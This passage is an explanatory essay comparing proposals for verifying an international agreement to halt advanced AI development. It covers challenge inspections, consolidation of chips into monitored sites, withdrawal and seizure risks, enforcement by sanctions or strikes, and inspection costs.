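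The agreement's main tool against such a project is the challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. A country would have to accept at most 20 a year. The Executive Council would have to approve each one unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which never took effect, would have required approval by 30 of its council's 51 members. To make up for blocked inspections, Scher and colleagues rely on each country's own intelligence work and on whistleblowers, whom other members would offer asylum.

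### Two other plans

Harack, Trager and colleagues start from more pessimistic assumptions in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly. They also expect armies and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to regulate too.

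On these assumptions, Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that verification would be possible after five years of serious effort. Countries would install purpose-built checking devices in their data centres. They would also create a data centre that both sides had examined and trusted, to run computations without exposing either side's secrets. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI in weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years.

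Scher and colleagues think their agreement could work if governments adopted it now. This is easier to reconcile with Harack and colleagues' judgement than it seems, because Scher and colleagues would switch off the chips they could not check, while Harack and colleagues are looking for a way to verify rules as sensitive work continues. Governments would probably find the second approach easier to accept, but it depends on equipment that engineers still have to build.

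*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues (2025), proposes six layers of verification. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, these include monitoring devices on and beside the chips, rerunning declared computing jobs, and protection for whistleblowers. Of the eight proposals they compare, only Scher and colleagues' agreement would move chips into monitored sites. If chips stayed where they are, owners would keep more freedom, but inspectors would have far more places to visit.

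### Inspectors as spies

The Soviet Union refused inspections in the arms agreements of the early 1970s because it feared espionage, but accepted them for intermediate-range missiles in 1987. Precautions against spying made inspections easier to accept. Under a later treaty, for example, inspectors counted warheads beneath a soft cover that hid their design. According to Baker, the IAEA reported in 1998 that it had no confirmed leaks from its inspection records since 1970.

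An AI developer would have to reveal much more about its model than the outline of a warhead reveals about the weapon. For any run above 10^22 operations, Scher and colleagues would give the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data, and copies of the model on request. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in person. Under one article, countries would not get access to models they did not train. This appears to conflict with another article, which would require the technical body to pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered.

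Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak sensitive information. They reply that inspectors could not take data off site, that the technical body would log its staff's access, and that military sites could have more automatic checks and fewer foreign visitors. They admit that countries may see this special treatment of military sites as unfair. The special treatment would also reduce direct inspection of the sites where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

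### Leaving with the chips

A government could also join the agreement, gather its chips at a few sites, and then withdraw and seize them. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a few years before it acquired nuclear weapons, and sanctions did not stop it.

Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice of withdrawal, during which the departing country would have to give up its covered clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable. Other members could still act against it afterwards. They found no precedent for such strict terms. A small country might comply, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China handing over its data centres in order to leave.

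The drafters therefore discuss physical safeguards, which their text does not require. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Important data centres could be located in third countries, which could confiscate the chips. The switches would probably deter withdrawal better than a treaty clause, but a rival or a hacker could abuse them.

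Destroying all AI chips would remove the danger of seizure, because a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues reject this option because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think inspections can make it safe enough to keep some chips.

### After a violation

Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse what happens after someone detects a violation. The nuclear treaty is not much more specific, since it sets no penalties. The IAEA reports serious cases to the United Nations, and governments decide how to respond.

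Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would give a country suspected of cheating five days to explain itself. In that time, about 5,800 H100s running at 40% efficiency could perform 10^24 operations, though a model trained with that much computation using current methods would be far from superintelligent. The council could then require more monitoring, make the country surrender hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips, and the others would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

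The drafters argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent, and that written limits, such as a ban on annexing territory, make it harder to abuse. They cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. The council could not formally find the United States or China guilty without that country's consent. Enforcement against either would therefore depend on the other's willingness to attack a nuclear power, and the threat would deter little if neither side believed it.

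### The cost

Inspecting AI chips would cost little compared with the chips themselves. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year before and during the pandemic, and had about $150 million for verification in 2022. In 2023 Baker estimated that chip inspections would cost anywhere from less than that amount to ten times as much, assuming they covered only large data centres.

Scher and colleagues' agreement would cover much smaller sites and keep inspectors there permanently. If countries consolidated their chips into 1,000 sites, with four inspectors at each, and each inspector cost $250,000 a year, the total would be $1 billion a year. That is about seven times the IAEA's verification budget, but only about the price of 32,000 H100s.

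The larger drawback is that the agreement would prevent useful AI from being built. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that it would hurt companies and financial markets and end the American lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller, or expects developers to solve the safety problems in time, has little reason to support a halt, but might still want a register of chips, which could serve a much looser agreement.

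Baker's history also supports starting smaller. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors, and its powers grew as governments became used to its inspections. Scher and colleagues similarly describe reaching their agreement gradually, with the United States and China first making limited declarations about their AI hardware. Later, the two governments would confidentially tell each other once a year where their data centres are and how much capacity they have. They have not yet agreed to exchange this information.
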